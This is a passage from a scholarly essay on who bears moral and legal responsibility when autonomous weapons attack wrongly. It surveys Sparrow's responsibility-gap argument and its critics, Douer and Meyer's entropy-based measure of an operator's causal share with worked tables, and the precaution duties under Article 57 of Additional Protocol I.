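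Simpson and Müller compare autonomous weapons to Mefloquine, a malaria drug that makes some patients hallucinate. Nobody can tell from one patient's hallucinations whether the drug is acceptably safe, since that depends on how many others took it and how well it protected them. They think a single failure of an autonomous weapon likewise doesn't show whether the weapon is reliable enough. On their account, public authorities would set the required reliability, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapon only in the conditions for which it was approved. Anyone who failed in one of these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths.

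If everyone did their duty, however, some deaths might be nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller suggest that it could be permissible to use a weapon that attacked one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, provided that it exposed non-combatants to less risk than an all-human force would and that this risk was as low as technology allows. If soldiers would make a wrong attack in 2 per cent of encounters, a weapon with a 1 per cent error rate would meet the first condition. It would fail the second if engineers could feasibly build a weapon with an error rate of 0.5 per cent.

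The argument is strongest when the alternative is to send soldiers into the same place. A commander might instead wait, use a weapon that needs human approval, or call off the attack, and any of these could be safer for civilians than sending either soldiers or the autonomous weapon. An army may also attack more often when a weapon spares its own soldiers, which could put civilians in more danger overall even if each attack is safer.

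### Sparrow's argument

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) starts from a stricter view of what war requires. He asks who should be put on trial when an autonomous aircraft bombs surrendering soldiers. His argument has four premises.

1. A war can be just only if it is possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. Sparrow thinks we owe this to our enemies as a minimal form of respect, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. Without it, rules against attacking civilians would apply to nobody. He accepts that accidents happen for which no one is responsible, but not a weapon that typically causes such deaths.
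2. The programmer is not responsible unless he or she was negligent. The makers may have warned buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong target, in which case the buyers took on the risk. A weapon that learns may also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares them to parents, who do not answer for what their children do after leaving home.
3. The commander is not responsible if the weapon really chose its own target. A commander who orders artillery fire answers for shells that land in the wrong place, because he or she accepted that risk. But an autonomous weapon's orders influence its choice without determining it. The more autonomous it is, the less fair it becomes to blame the person who sent it.
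4. The machine is not responsible because nobody can punish it. Punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move us to sympathy or remorse. A machine capable of that would have moral claims of its own, so sending it to die in place of soldiers would no longer spare anyone.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical. An army could declare the commander responsible anyway, but it would risk punishing officers for something they did not control. Either the victims or the officer would suffer an injustice. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but not mature enough to answer for what they do.

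Sparrow's argument depends mostly on the third premise, which does not apply to most existing weapons. Sparrow himself compares the autonomous weapons of his time to other long-range weapons that may go astray. By that reasoning, the crew that launches a Harpy is in much the same position as an artillery crew. His argument is about machines that form and revise their own aims, and it is hard to say how close a V2U comes to that without knowing how it works. A drone that classifies vehicles with a neural network may make mistakes nobody expected, but that does not mean it has chosen to disobey.

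Sparrow also doubts that human approval is a lasting solution. He writes that it avoids the problem for now, but that armies will be under pressure to remove human approvers because battles will become too fast for them and enemies will attack their radio links.

### The commander who accepted the risk

The most direct reply is that people can be held responsible for choosing to use an unpredictable weapon. Miller argues that politicians and commanders are responsible for unjust deaths caused by a weapon they deployed if they knew, or should have known, that it might cause such deaths. Wood compares the person who activates the weapon to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. The soldier controls whether to throw the grenade, though not where the fragments go.

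Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, and Simpson and Müller use the comparison to argue against him. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted children in central Africa and armed them. Simpson and Müller have no doubt that he is responsible for the people those children killed. They argue that it is negligent to give a weapon to someone who lacks the competence to use it, and that an adult who does so is still at fault if the child or machine is almost competent.

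This reply refutes the claim that unpredictability always breaks the link between commander and victim. In the 50 encounters, the activator cannot foresee which one will go wrong but can foresee a 39 per cent chance that at least one will. The comparison with Kony is weaker than it seems, however, because arming abducted children was wrong before any of them fired a shot, whereas an activator may have taken a small risk for a good reason. If the weapon then kills a farmer, the activator should explain the decision and may owe the family something, but does not clearly deserve blame. Simpson and Müller accept that there may be nobody to blame in such a case.

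The reply also doesn't cover dangers that nobody could have known about. Wood's defence covers only users who act in good faith and understand their weapon's limits, and it excludes weapons that go on learning in the field. Even if a weapon doesn't learn, the battlefield can change after activation. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive, and the drones search for them one by one. If the drones then attack unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the attack on the formation is responsible for each later choice. A time limit or a rule to stop if the formation breaks up would have helped, and a commander who could easily have set one has a weaker excuse.

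### Responsibility along the chain of command

Several people's decisions may together account for what one commander's decision does not. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that Sparrow's problem has a solution within the military chain of command. Schieman defends a similar view with the case of Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a 14-year-old girl and killed her parents and young sister. Green had told fellow soldiers, a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman holds Green fully to blame, but also blames the superiors who kept an obviously dangerous man armed and on duty.

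Schieman thinks commanders have a duty to assess what a weapon that cannot make moral judgments can safely do, and to restrict it by place, time and type of target, as they already do with soldiers. Sparrow worries that this is unfair to officers. Schieman answers "so much the worse for fairness", because command has always been a heavy burden.

Green's superiors clearly share the blame because they ignored repeated warnings. A faulty classifier, by contrast, may give no warning before its first mistake. Where there were signs, as with Patriot's false tracks, different people may each have seen only a few of them. Investigators can use the chain of command to help work out who should have put those signs together, but it is possible that nobody was at fault. After the two Patriot shootdowns, inquiries found failings at many levels and nobody was publicly punished.

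Dismissing fairness is also dangerous. If an officer must answer for a weapon regardless of what he or she was told about it, the armed force and the manufacturer have less reason to disclose its faults. The officer who ordered the activation could then become a moral crumple zone, as a supervisor could. Civilian engineers present another difficulty because they may understand the weapon's weaknesses better than anyone in the chain of command, but they are outside it.

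### Miller's collective responsibility

Miller's account of responsibility can include the engineers. He treats collective responsibility as joint responsibility, which belongs to individuals rather than to a separate group mind. People act jointly when each does a part to achieve a shared end that none could achieve alone. Each is responsible for that part and, together with the others, for the result. In his example of a drone strike, an analyst decides that a man is planting a bomb, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. All three are morally responsible for the man's death, even if only the commander is accountable under military rules. Designers and manufacturers who knew that a weapon was unpredictable share responsibility for the harm it causes.

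Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, says there is no gap in moral responsibility for such weapons, even if there is a legal one. He thinks institutions can close gaps by creating posts with new duties. For example, an army could make a named officer responsible for collecting reports of false targets and sending them to every unit that uses the weapon. If a warning then failed to arrive, investigators would know who should have sent it.

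This approach is better at preventing responsibility gaps than at filling them. It also depends on people having acted together toward a shared aim. A programmer who wrote part of an image classifier for a farming company, which an arms manufacturer later bought, did not share the aim of attacking anyone. When many people did share that aim, Miller still has to say how much responsibility each one bears. He suggests that punishment could depend partly on each person's contribution, with commanders usually punished more than their subordinates, but a hundred small contributions to one wrong engagement would be hard to measure.

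Miller argues that people can be held responsible for weapons with no human intervention, but he would still prohibit these weapons. He argues that machines cannot understand moral principles and can only follow substitutes for them, such as a rule to shoot at armed figures in a certain colour of uniform. People who understand the principles should therefore stay in control. He also finds it very hard to see why anyone would design a weapon without an override if they could include one. In his 2025 article, he mostly assumes that these weapons should be banned and refers readers to his earlier book for the full argument.

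He would prefer weapons that need human approval wherever they can do the job, but would permit some supervised weapons under strict conditions. He describes three kinds of situation. In the first, people have enough time and information to judge soundly whether to override each attack. In the second, so many attackers arrive that only the machine can deal with them individually, but a person can still decide whether to begin the defence and can stop it at any time. In the third, a single attacker approaches with civilians nearby. Someone could physically stop the weapon but would not have time to make an informed decision, and the attacker may kill a great many civilians if it gets through.

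Miller thinks that even using a weapon with no human intervention might sometimes be justified, and he holds the commanders who decided to deploy it responsible for the result. This sensibly answers the worry that supervisors will be blamed for not using vetoes they could not use. When a human supervises the weapon, he does hold the operator responsible for failing to override it when the procedures require it. That is fair only if the procedures describe something the operator could see and act on.

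The third permission is hard to reconcile with the ban, though. A gun that fires near civilians might be allowed even if its supervisor cannot make an informed choice, while a Harpy launched for one hour over an empty desert would be forbidden because nobody could call it back. Yet the gun's supervisor contributes little more to the choice of target than the Harpy's crew does, and the Harpy endangers fewer people. An enemy can also jam the link that an override needs. That is a military reason, not a moral one, to build weapons without an override, but it may be obvious to a state facing heavy jamming.

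### Directives written in advance

Another approach is to decide who will be responsible before the weapon is used. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person could agree to answer for an autonomous weapon's actions even with no other causal connection to them, in return for the prestige of a high office. Someone would then always be answerable for a mistake, but that person would have no more control over the weapon than before. Sparrow's complaint about unfairness is weaker if the person truly volunteered, but it applies again if an officer has to sign to be promoted or if nobody has explained the weapon's faults.

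Devitt's proposal would require more of the person who signs. It is modelled on advance care directives, in which patients record what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. In an "advance control directive", a commander would decide beforehand how a weapon should act when people cannot intervene. The commander would first work through simulated engagements with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They could slow down an attack that would last only a second, or speed up a patrol in which almost nothing happens for weeks.

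The directive would describe the weapon, the conditions in which it works and the missions it may carry out. It would record the commander's aims and attitude to risk, and separate the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour the commander authorized. The weapon would also have to keep records for later review. Devitt suggests that the commander who signs the directive should know the weapon intimately, and that more senior commanders should understand its main decision points and accept ultimate responsibility for its deployment.

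Devitt holds that commanders are morally responsible only if they decide freely, know the relevant facts and are capable of the task, which includes reasoning about probabilities. A commander who signed after seeing only the favourable test results would not have made a free and informed decision, so the signature would do little to establish responsibility. This protects activators better than Champagne and Tonkens's bargain does, because a superior who withheld the unfavourable results could not use the signature to avoid blame.

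The medical comparison also suggests that directives for weapons could fail. Devitt acknowledges a lot of evidence that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and patients cannot foresee the choices they will face. She thinks weapons may be easier to plan for, because people can restrict what weapons do. But an enemy, unlike an illness, will look for situations that the planners did not imagine. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough, and a directive may not explain unexpected behaviour in the field.

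A directive would be most useful for risks that people can estimate. For the weapon in the 50 encounters, it could state the error rate that the activator was given, the expected number of encounters and when the weapon must switch itself off. If the weapon then killed a farmer, investigators could see whether someone had knowingly accepted a 39 per cent chance of a wrong engagement or nobody had calculated it.

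## Measuring how much the operator contributes to the outcome

A signed directive shows investigators what risk the activator accepted. It is harder to tell how much an approver or supervisor contributes afterwards, because each engagement results from both the operator's actions and the software's. At one extreme, an operator in a closed room presses a button to authorize a shot every time a light comes on. This operator has role responsibility for every shot but almost no causal responsibility, since a simple switch could do the same job. At the other extreme, a gunner ignores the computer and picks each target by eye.

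*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018; final version 2020) proposes a way to calculate where an operator falls between these extremes. The model applies to many kinds of automation, but its main example is a weapon that finds and classifies targets by itself.

### Entropy and the operator's share

The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is high when an outcome is hard to predict and zero when it is certain. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss of a coin with two heads has none. An event with a 25 per cent chance has an entropy of about 0.81 bits, a little less than the coin toss, because anyone who bet against it would usually win. For an event with probability *p*, the formula is

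*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

Let *Y* be the machine's classification of a track as a target or not, and *X* the operator's choice to engage or abort. *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about what the operator will do with a track. *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know how the machine classified it. The operator's share of causal responsibility is

*H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*).

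The operator's share is zero if the operator always follows the machine, because the operator's choices can then be predicted exactly from the machine's classification. The share reaches 100 per cent when knowing the classification doesn't help predict those choices at all.

Suppose a machine examines 100 tracks and flags 25 of them as targets. One operator engages 24 of the flagged tracks and 1 of the others. Another engages 15 of the flagged tracks and 10 of the others. Each operator engages 25 tracks, so *H*(*X*) is 0.811 for both. To find *H*(*X*|*Y*), we calculate the uncertainty separately for flagged and unflagged tracks, then weight the results by each group's share of the tracks, 0.25 and 0.75.

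| | Follows the machine closely | Often departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged tracks engaged | 24 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Other tracks engaged | 1 of 75 | 10 of 75 |
| Uncertainty about a flagged track | 0.242 | 0.971 |
| Uncertainty about another track | 0.102 | 0.567 |
| Weighted average | 0.25 × 0.242 + 0.75 × 0.102 = 0.137 | 0.25 × 0.971 + 0.75 × 0.567 = 0.668 |
| Operator's share | 0.137 / 0.811 = 17% | 0.668 / 0.811 = 82% |

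### What the model predicts

To predict the operator's share for a weapon that nobody has used yet, Douer and Meyer had to assume how the operator would behave. They assumed the operator has some information that the machine lacks, such as a camera image when the machine relies on radar. The operator also knows how accurate the machine is, combines the two sources perfectly and, in the basic case, wants the same things as the machine's designers.

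Detection sensitivity describes a detector's accuracy by how far apart its readings from targets and from other objects tend to be. With a neutral threshold, a detector with a sensitivity of 1 catches 69 per cent of targets and wrongly flags 31 per cent of other objects. At a sensitivity of 2.3, it catches 87 per cent and wrongly flags 13 per cent.

The published figures are based on 20 per cent of the objects being targets and a payoff ratio of 2/3. With this ratio, the loss from hitting a wrong target instead of sparing it is two-thirds of the loss from missing a real target instead of hitting it. That may suit a base under missile attack but is unlikely to suit a battery beside an airline route. Douer and Meyer report that other values lead to the same broad conclusions, as long as the operator and the designers agree on those values.

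The operator's share of responsibility falls below 20 per cent when the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the human's, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as high. When the machine's sensitivity is less than a third of the human's, the operator is almost fully responsible. If the two are equally sensitive, the operator's share is 40 to 60 per cent when both are accurate and 60 to 80 per cent when both are poor, because the operator has less reason to use a poor machine's advice.

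The operator's share can rise when the operator and the weapon's designers have different priorities, even if the machine is much better at telling targets apart. With a machine three times as sensitive as the human, the operator's share is normally below 10 per cent. It rises to between 40 and 50 per cent if the operator's threshold for firing is more than ten times higher or lower than the machine's. For example, designers might set a weapon to fire at anything doubtful, while its operator worries about shooting down an airliner. The operator then has good reason to overrule the machine.

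These results support the suspicion that a human in the loop may contribute very little. They also mean that an operator's share in the outcome can shrink even if the job stays the same. If new software triples the machine's sensitivity, the operator has the same duties and controls, but a sensible operator will overrule the machine far less often. An army could restore some of that share by adding a good camera to improve the operator's own judgment.

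### Measured and felt responsibility

People may not behave like the model's ideal operator. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested this with 60 students who played quality inspectors in a factory. Each student saw rectangles of different heights and had to reject the defective ones, which made up 40 per cent of the total and tended to be taller. A red or green light showed how the machine had classified each item. Students gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

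The researchers controlled the students' accuracy by changing how much the heights of good and defective items overlapped. Half the students had a sensitivity of 1 and half had 2.3. Each student used both a less accurate machine (sensitivity 1) and a more accurate one (2.3), for 100 trials each. The first 50 trials with each machine were mainly practice. The researchers calculated each student's actual share from his or her choices. They also asked the students how much they had relied on the machine and whether they could have done as well without it, and combined the answers into a rating of felt responsibility from 1 to 7.

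| Student's accuracy | Machine's accuracy | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt responsibility (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | High | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The predictions were fairly good except when inaccurate students had an accurate machine. These students should have followed the machine almost always, but they overrated their own ability and overruled it too often. With the machine's help, their sensitivity was 2.0, below the machine's own 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light.

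In a second experiment with 30 students, all with low accuracy, the researchers compared two accurate machines with different thresholds. One was set to the same priorities as the students. The other flagged 99.6 per cent of defective items but also 65 per cent of good ones. The model predicted that the students' share would be 12 per cent with the first machine and 73 per cent with the second. The measured shares were 43 and 85 per cent, and felt responsibility was 2.3 and 4.2 respectively. As the model predicted, the students contributed more with the machine whose priorities differed from theirs.

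Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One’s Own or Another Person’s Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, found similar results with 30 pairs of students. One student in each pair did the task while the other watched. The students doing the task again had low accuracy. Their measured share was 81 per cent with the less accurate machine and 49 per cent with the more accurate one, while the predicted shares were 69 and 12 per cent. Participants in all three experiments therefore tended to overrule a better machine.

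This research measured "felt responsibility" by asking students about reliance and contribution. A low rating therefore meant that a student thought the machine had contributed most to the outcome, not that the student would have felt innocent after a fatal mistake. In the 2019 experiments, the ratings also depended more on how good the students thought the machine was than on their actual contribution.

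In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked about moral responsibility directly. In their simulation, 274 people oversaw a delivery drone that got into difficulty ten times. Each time, participants saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to select one or reject them all. A support system let some participants choose any of the six and limited others to four, two or one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

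Participants with only one available action felt less morally responsible for a crash than the rest, while those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. A second action was therefore enough to make people feel more responsible, even though no action could have prevented the last crash. But some participants had crashed the drone earlier through poor choices, which may partly explain their ratings. Participants rejected every action in only 44 of 2,800 decisions, probably because doing so could not save the drone. Those with one action could formally refuse it, but this did not make them feel as responsible as people with a real alternative.

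### When a veto comes too late

Douer and Meyer also found that an approver and a supervisor can have equal shares. In their model, both have the same information and always make the final decision, so the calculation is the same for both. They conclude that the difference is "not always as substantial as commonly perceived", though importantly their model leaves out time.

The general version of the model measures uncertainty about *Z*, what the weapon does. If the operator always makes the final decision, *Z* is the same as *X*, the operator's choice, so the simpler formula works. The model also assumes that nothing blocks information inside the system. A veto that arrives after launch breaks both assumptions, because the supervisor has chosen to abort but the weapon has already fired.

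Suppose that the machine again flags 25 of 100 tracks. The operator cannot add targets, but would let the weapon fire at 15 of the flagged tracks and stop it from firing at the other 10. If the operator has enough time for every decision, the weapon fires 15 times, and the total uncertainty about its actions is 0.610. The uncertainty that remains once we know the machine's classification is 0.25 × 0.971, or 0.243, so the operator's share is 0.243 / 0.610, or 40 per cent. The share is the same for an approver and a supervisor. The table shows how the supervisor's share changes if some vetoes come too late.

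| Vetoes that arrive in time | Tracks the weapon fires at | Supervisor's share of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 15 | 40% |
| 5 of 10 | 20 | 25% |
| 2 of 10 | 23 | 13% |
| 0 of 10 | 25 | 0% |

The supervisor makes the same judgments in every row. The simpler formula would give a share of 40 per cent each time, because it counts the supervisor's decisions even when they have no effect. It would overstate the supervisor's contribution most when the veto window was shortest. Crews use automatic mode mainly because time is short, so the equal shares are least likely to apply where armed forces most need supervised weapons.

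Delay affects an approver differently. If only three of the approver's 15 approvals arrive in time, the weapon fires at three tracks and the approver's share rises to 68 per cent, although the approver's judgment is no better. This happens because the formula counts everything that the machine's classification does not explain, including slowness, as the human's contribution. Part of the late supervisor's 13 per cent likewise depends on which vetoes happened to arrive in time.

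Douer and Meyer suggest that a future model could include how fast a person can process information. It would also need to separate judgment from delay. None of their experiments tested this, because the students never had to act before a weapon fired.

### Bad judgment can raise the score

An operator who ignored the screen and tossed a coin for each track would have a share of 100 per cent, because the machine's classification would not help predict the result. Random mistakes also raise the operator's share, but by less. If the 25 tracks flagged in the first example were the only real targets, the operator with a share of 17 per cent made two mistakes, missing one target and firing at one wrong track, and the operator with a share of 82 per cent made twenty. The second operator's share would still be 82 per cent if the machine had made the twenty mistakes and the operator had been right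 every time.

A measure of causal responsibility can reasonably give a high score to a person who overrules a good machine at random, since that person affects who gets hit. But Douer and Meyer also propose using the score to measure how meaningful human involvement is. For that purpose it needs a separate measure of accuracy, because otherwise an army could raise its operators' scores by training them badly. The inaccurate students with an accurate machine had a share of responsibility almost four times as high as predicted, and their interventions made the results worse.

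The score can also mislead at the other end of the scale. An operator who always did the opposite of what the machine recommended would have a share of zero, because every choice could still be predicted from the machine's classification. No sensible operator would behave like this, but the example shows that the formula measures how predictable operators are, not whether they obey.

### Two supervisors with a score of zero

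Suppose two supervisors each watch a weapon fire at all 25 tracks it has flagged. The first has half a minute and a clear camera image for each track, checks them all and agrees with every flag. The second sees each track only after launch. Both have a share of zero. But if one of the tracks was an airliner, only the first supervisor could have saved it, and investigators would have good reason to ask what the camera showed.

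*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a real Israeli cheese factory where an operator with a share of zero could have intervened. A sensor alerts the control room when a milk tank is empty, and the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. Once a month, on average, one of the 30 sensors fails and reports that a full tank is empty. Flushing that tank ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. The operator could prevent this by climbing a ladder and looking inside, but an unnecessary check delays production and costs 750 shekels.

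Checking is rarely worthwhile because 99.975 per cent of the alerts are correct. Operators estimated that they could tell whether a tank was empty without the sensor about nine times out of ten. Even when an operator thinks that a tank still contains milk, there is a 99.775 per cent chance that the alert is right. Flushing the tank then has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with about 748 for checking it. A rational operator always obeys the alert, and so has a share of zero. (Most of the colleagues whom the researchers asked nevertheless held the operator fully responsible for ruining a full tank.)

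The operator in the factory has a share of zero because the machine is reliable, even though the ladder gives them a real chance to stop a mistake. A supervisor whose veto always comes too late also has a share of zero, but for a different reason. To tell the two cases apart, investigators have to ask whether a different choice would have changed the outcome.

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) bases its measure on this question. In its example, a candidate who wins an election 6–5 needed all six votes, so each of those voters is fully responsible for the victory. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to change their votes before any one vote could decide the result. A voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the number of changes needed, so it is 1 in the close election and 1/6 in the landslide.

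By this measure, a supervisor who could have stopped the shot is fully responsible for it. A supervisor whose veto would have arrived after launch is not fully responsible, because the veto could have worked only if something else had also been different, such as the time of the launch. This may seem harsh on the first supervisor if they had no reason to suspect a mistake, so Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which takes account of what the person knew. If the supervisor thought there was a 1 per cent chance that the target was an airliner, the degree of blame for shooting one down would be 0.01.

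*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) likewise compares an action with an alternative and reduces the blame if the action was the more efficient of the two. Such comparisons are suited to investigating a known accident. Douer and Meyer object that Chockler and Halpern's measure is of limited use to designers, who need to know how much an operator will contribute on average across many uncertain situations.

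Neither kind of score for the operator shows who is responsible for the rest. The ResQu model includes only a human and a machine, so it treats a commander's choice of threshold or a crew's choice of speed limits as part of the machine. If a supervisor's share is 10 per cent, the other 90 per cent still has to be divided among the people who designed the weapon, set its limits and switched it on.

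### Judging a single engagement

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds two measures for a single past event, because an average share over many tracks cannot show how much an operator contributed to one particular mistake. The first estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the operator rather than the machine. The second estimates how reasonable the decision was, given what the operator knew and how bad each possible mistake would be.

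In one worked example, a machine reports a signal. The chance that the signal is real is 72 per cent on the machine's evidence alone, 1 per cent on the operator's own observation alone and 8 per cent on both together. The operator rejects the signal, which turns out to be real. The operator's information share is 79 per cent, so the decision depended mostly on human evidence, but its reasonableness score is the maximum of 1. Someone who always rejected a signal on this evidence would be wrong 8 per cent of the time without having made a poor choice. Using both scores separates an operator's influence from fault, which the average score cannot do.

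The score for reasonableness depends on the scale investigators use for costs. In another of the examples, the operator's options are almost equally good, and the slightly worse one scores 78 per cent. Doubling every cost and benefit would lower that score to about 62 per cent without changing how the options compare. The score is therefore a poor guide to degrees of fault unless investigators agree on the scale beforehand.

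These newer measures still leave out the time needed to decide. They also count only the information the operator had at the moment of decision, much as Admiral Crowe judged Captain Rogers of the Vincennes by what was in his mind. Rogers's air-warfare adviser did not look at the display that showed the airliner climbing. The measures would treat the airliner's altitude as unknown to the adviser, so investigators would still have to decide whether he should have looked.

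## Who must take precautions under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I

Whether Rogers's adviser should have looked at his display is partly a legal question, because the law of war requires attackers to check certain things before they fire. The main rule, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, lists the precautions armed forces must take to spare civilians. The protocol is a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 parties. Article 57 does not mention weapons that choose their own targets, so lawyers have to work out which of the people involved with such a weapon owes each duty.

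### The duties and the people who owe them

Article 57 begins with a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. This duty extends beyond attacks and applies to every rank, including the general who decides where to place a battery and the soldier who watches its screen.

The more detailed duties in paragraph 2(a) fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to avoid, or at least minimize, harm to civilians. Under the rule of proportionality, they must not launch an attack that they expect to cause civilian harm excessive compared with the military advantage.

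Under paragraph 2(b), an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive, but the paragraph does not specify who must do this. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists this duty in its online casebook separately from the additional duties of those who plan or decide upon an attack. On the usual reading, it also binds the people who carry out the attack, such as a pilot who sees that a supposed army truck is a school bus. Paragraph 2(b) also does not contain the word "feasible". CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, a guide by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, cautions that the standards vary between planning, deciding upon and executing an attack, and that feasibility limits only some of the duties.

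Attackers must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one they can attack with the least danger to civilians. This duty to choose between targets matters little in air defence because the enemy decides which missiles arrive.

The person who "decides" need not be senior. Schmitt and Thurnher, both then at the US Naval War College, explain in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that planned American attacks need higher-level approval as the likely harm to civilians rises. When an attack is unplanned, the pilot or the commander on the ground often judges proportionality. They add that a commander's decision does not relieve anyone else involved of their own responsibility.

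### Friendly aircraft, rockets and airliners

Article 57 protects civilians, so it does not govern friendly fire, such as when Patriot crews killed British and American airmen or when Gettysburg fired on Super Hornets. Of the shootdowns by Vincennes, Gettysburg and the Patriot batteries, only that of Iran Air Flight 655 by Vincennes killed civilians, but neither the United States nor Iran was a party to the Protocol.

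It is also debatable whether shooting down a rocket is an attack. Article 49 of the Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". One could argue that destroying an unmanned rocket in flight hurts nobody and only blocks the enemy's attack. But the definition expressly includes defence, and the rocket belongs to the enemy. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats shooting down projectiles as an attack. It lists missiles and other projectiles among the military objectives that autonomous weapons attack, and it describes the supervisors of close-in guns as able to "cancel or suspend an attack".

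The broader view makes more sense for a crew that may have misidentified its target. If the duty to verify targets did not cover rockets, the crew would have to identify the object before knowing whether they had a duty to identify it. The duty of constant care applies either way, because it covers all military operations.

Article 49 ties the detailed rules to warfare that may affect civilians on land, so one could argue that they do not protect airliner passengers in the air. But paragraph 4 of Article 57 separately requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air, and the detailed rules may still apply because wreckage can kill people on the ground. It is simplest to assume that the whole list applies to the imaginary base-defence battery that shoots down an airliner.

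### What "feasible" means

When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it defined "feasible" as "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time, including military needs and the protection of civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher adopt this definition and judge feasibility by what is reasonable. In their example, an army could send a drone to narrow down the enemy's location before it launches an autonomous weapon. It must do so if this would measurably improve identification, unless the risk to the drone is too great or the drone is needed for more important work elsewhere.

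Hitting the wrong target therefore does not automatically breach Article 57. In the earlier example of a weapon with 50 encounters, the activator could foresee a 39 per cent chance of at least one wrong engagement. If civilians were nearby, the legal questions would be whether a feasible check or a less dangerous weapon would have reduced that chance, and whether the expected harm was excessive.

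Whether a precaution is feasible also depends on when someone could have taken it, so one that is infeasible for an operator may have been easy for a planner. The crew of the Vincennes could not have retuned their only civilian radio to reach an air traffic controller in the last minute before the captain's decision, but someone could have fitted another radio or arranged a contact before the ship sailed.

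Some states worried about how far down the ranks these duties would reach. When Switzerland ratified the Protocol in 1982, it declared that paragraph 2 bound only commanders at battalion or group level and above. A battery is normally smaller than a battalion, so under this declaration neither its approver nor its supervisor would have owed these duties. Switzerland withdrew the declaration in 2005.

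A British statement is more useful for judging supervisors. The United Kingdom understands that the duty to cancel an attack "only extends to those who have the authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend it. Rank is irrelevant on this test, so a corporal with a working stop button and enough time owes the duty, while a general who hears about the engagement afterwards does not. This is only one state's understanding, but the alternative would require people to do the impossible.

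The United Kingdom also holds that commanders must act on information from all sources "reasonably available to them at the relevant time". The altitude on the adviser's display would meet that standard because he could have read it at a glance. An air traffic controller's knowledge would meet it only if someone could have reached the controller in time.

The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but Schmitt and Thurnher regard the duty to take precautions as customary international law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual also requires feasible precautions in planning and conducting attacks, and it places the duties on people, not weapons. The United States therefore accepts much of the substance of Article 57, but other states can't hold it to the exact wording.

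### One engagement or a whole night?

The main duties fall on whoever plans or decides upon "an attack", so who must take precautions depends on how much shooting counts as one attack. If a battery spends ten hours overnight in automatic mode and fires at eight tracks, this could be eight attacks, or a single attack that began when the activator switched on automatic fire.

If there were eight attacks, it is hard to identify anyone who decided upon each of them. A supervisor who had half a minute and a clear camera image could fairly be said to have done so by letting each shot go ahead, but one who had half a second could not. If nobody decided, then nobody verified the targets, and using automatic mode was unlawful from the start. That would rule out many of the defensive systems that armed forces have used for decades.

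If the night counts as one attack, the activator clearly decided upon it, but could not examine objects that had not yet arrived. At most, the activator could verify that anything in the chosen sector with a certain speed, height and course was very likely to be an enemy missile.

Treating the night as one attack can also hide a short period of high risk. Suppose an airliner carrying forty people is due to pass between nine and ten o'clock, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the battery will shoot it down. The expected loss is 0.4 civilian lives. An activator who considers the whole night weighs this loss against ten hours of protection for the base, while one who considers that hour separately must weigh it against one hour of protection. The second activator is also more likely to see the obvious precaution of requiring human approval from nine to ten and keeping the other nine hours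 automatic.

Several states, including the United Kingdom, have declared that the military advantage of an attack means the advantage of the attack as a whole, not of isolated parts. That reading supports counting several coordinated strikes together when judging proportionality, but it does not clearly support treating every shot in a long period of automatic fire as one attack, especially if the shots are hours apart and respond to unrelated threats.

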